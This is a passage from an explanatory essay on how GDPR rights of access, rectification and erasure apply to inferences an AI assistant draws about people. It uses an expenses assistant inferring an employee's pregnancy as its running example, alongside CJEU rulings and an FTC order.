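Critics can fairly object that "acceptable" is vague and that two regulators might disagree about the battery. An organisation might also have to reveal trade secrets to defend its method. The GDPR already requires fairness and accuracy, so part of the new right may duplicate existing duties. Wachter and Mittelstadt reply that courts had read those duties as mostly about inputs and had left the quality of decisions to other laws.

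The trade secret objection has weakened since 2019. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The CJEU ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. If the company that made the assessment claimed that these were secret, it had to show them to the regulator or court, which would weigh the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

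The larger difficulty for AI assistants is that the proposal assumes somebody plans the inference. A lender can justify one scoring formula before using it on a million applicants, but nobody can justify in advance each conclusion an assistant might reach while sorting receipts. An organisation could still apply the three conditions to kinds of conclusion, for instance by deciding that an expenses assistant never has an acceptable reason to infer anything about someone's health. It could also apply them when someone wants to act on a conclusion.

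### May a person see the conclusion?

In the EU, a person may usually see a conclusion about them that an organisation has stored. In *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's paper were the candidate's personal data because they assessed the candidate. The right of access therefore covers opinions as well as facts. It can include conclusions in an AI assistant's memory or reasoning traces, as well as its final answers. An earlier ruling, *YS* (2014), limits this right. It allowed immigration applicants to see the facts about themselves in an official's legal analysis, but not the analysis itself.

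The right of access covers the data an organisation holds, not everything a model could infer from it. An employee who asked before the assistant wrote the expense report would see the taxi fares and the calendar but no mention of pregnancy. Answering a request can also create a new aggregation, because the organisation has to gather everything it has concluded about one person into one file, so it should check the requester's identity carefully.

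The right of access may become narrower. The leaked omnibus draft would have let organisations refuse an access request if the person was using it for purposes other than protecting their data. Workers, including Uber drivers, have relied on access requests in employment disputes. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

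### May they correct it?

The GDPR gives people a right to correct inaccurate data, and guidance that the EU's regulators adopted in 2018 applies this right to profiles and scores as well as to the data behind them. The right is easy to use when the assistant states something false. For example, an employee who isn't pregnant can have "antenatal appointments" corrected.

A conclusion is harder to challenge as inaccurate when it is a probability. The regulators' guidance describes a medical system that places a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. If the patient never develops it, the label was not necessarily inaccurate, because it stated only a risk. The patient can still add a statement, for example that a more thorough examination found no problem. This creates an odd incentive, because an assistant is more honest when it hedges its conclusions, but hedging also makes them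 harder to correct.

### Must it go when a source is erased?

Under the GDPR, a conclusion derived from a source is separate personal data and needs its own legal ground. No rule requires deleting the conclusion along with the source, so whether it must be deleted depends largely on why the source was deleted.

| Why the organisation erased the source | What this means for the conclusion |
|---|---|
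| The person withdrew consent | It must go if it depended on that consent and no other ground applies |
| The organisation had no right to the source | It will usually have to go, since unlawful processing produced it |
| The source was wrong | The organisation must check it again and correct or erase it if it no longer holds |
| The source's storage period ended | It may stay for as long as its own purpose requires |

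To recheck a conclusion after losing a source, an organisation must work out how much the conclusion depended on that source. Suppose the probability that the employee is pregnant was 2% before any evidence, her taxi fares have a likelihood ratio of 30, and her private appointments have a ratio of 4. Together they raise the probability to 71%. Without the appointments, it is 38%. If the fares turn out to belong to a colleague, it drops to 8%, and the conclusion has almost no support left. The organisation can discover this only if it kept a record of which sources led to the conclusion.

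A person can also ask the organisation to erase the conclusion without erasing its sources. They have a good case if the organisation doesn't need the conclusion, as in the expense report, or had no exception under Article 9 for drawing it. The organisation can refuse if another law requires it to keep the conclusion or if it needs the conclusion for a legal claim. But if the fares, the directory and the calendar remain, the assistant may reach the same conclusion next month, so erasure is of little use unless the organisation also stops the assistant from doing so.

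In the United States, regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete both data and what they derived from it. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. The Commission had accused the company of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping their photos after they closed their accounts. The order applied only to Everalbum, and its users had no right to demand the models' deletion themselves.

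Copies sent to other people are harder to correct or erase. The GDPR requires an organisation that corrects or erases data to tell everyone it sent the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The organisation would have to tell the manager who received the expense report to delete the sentence about antenatal appointments, but the manager would still know what it said.
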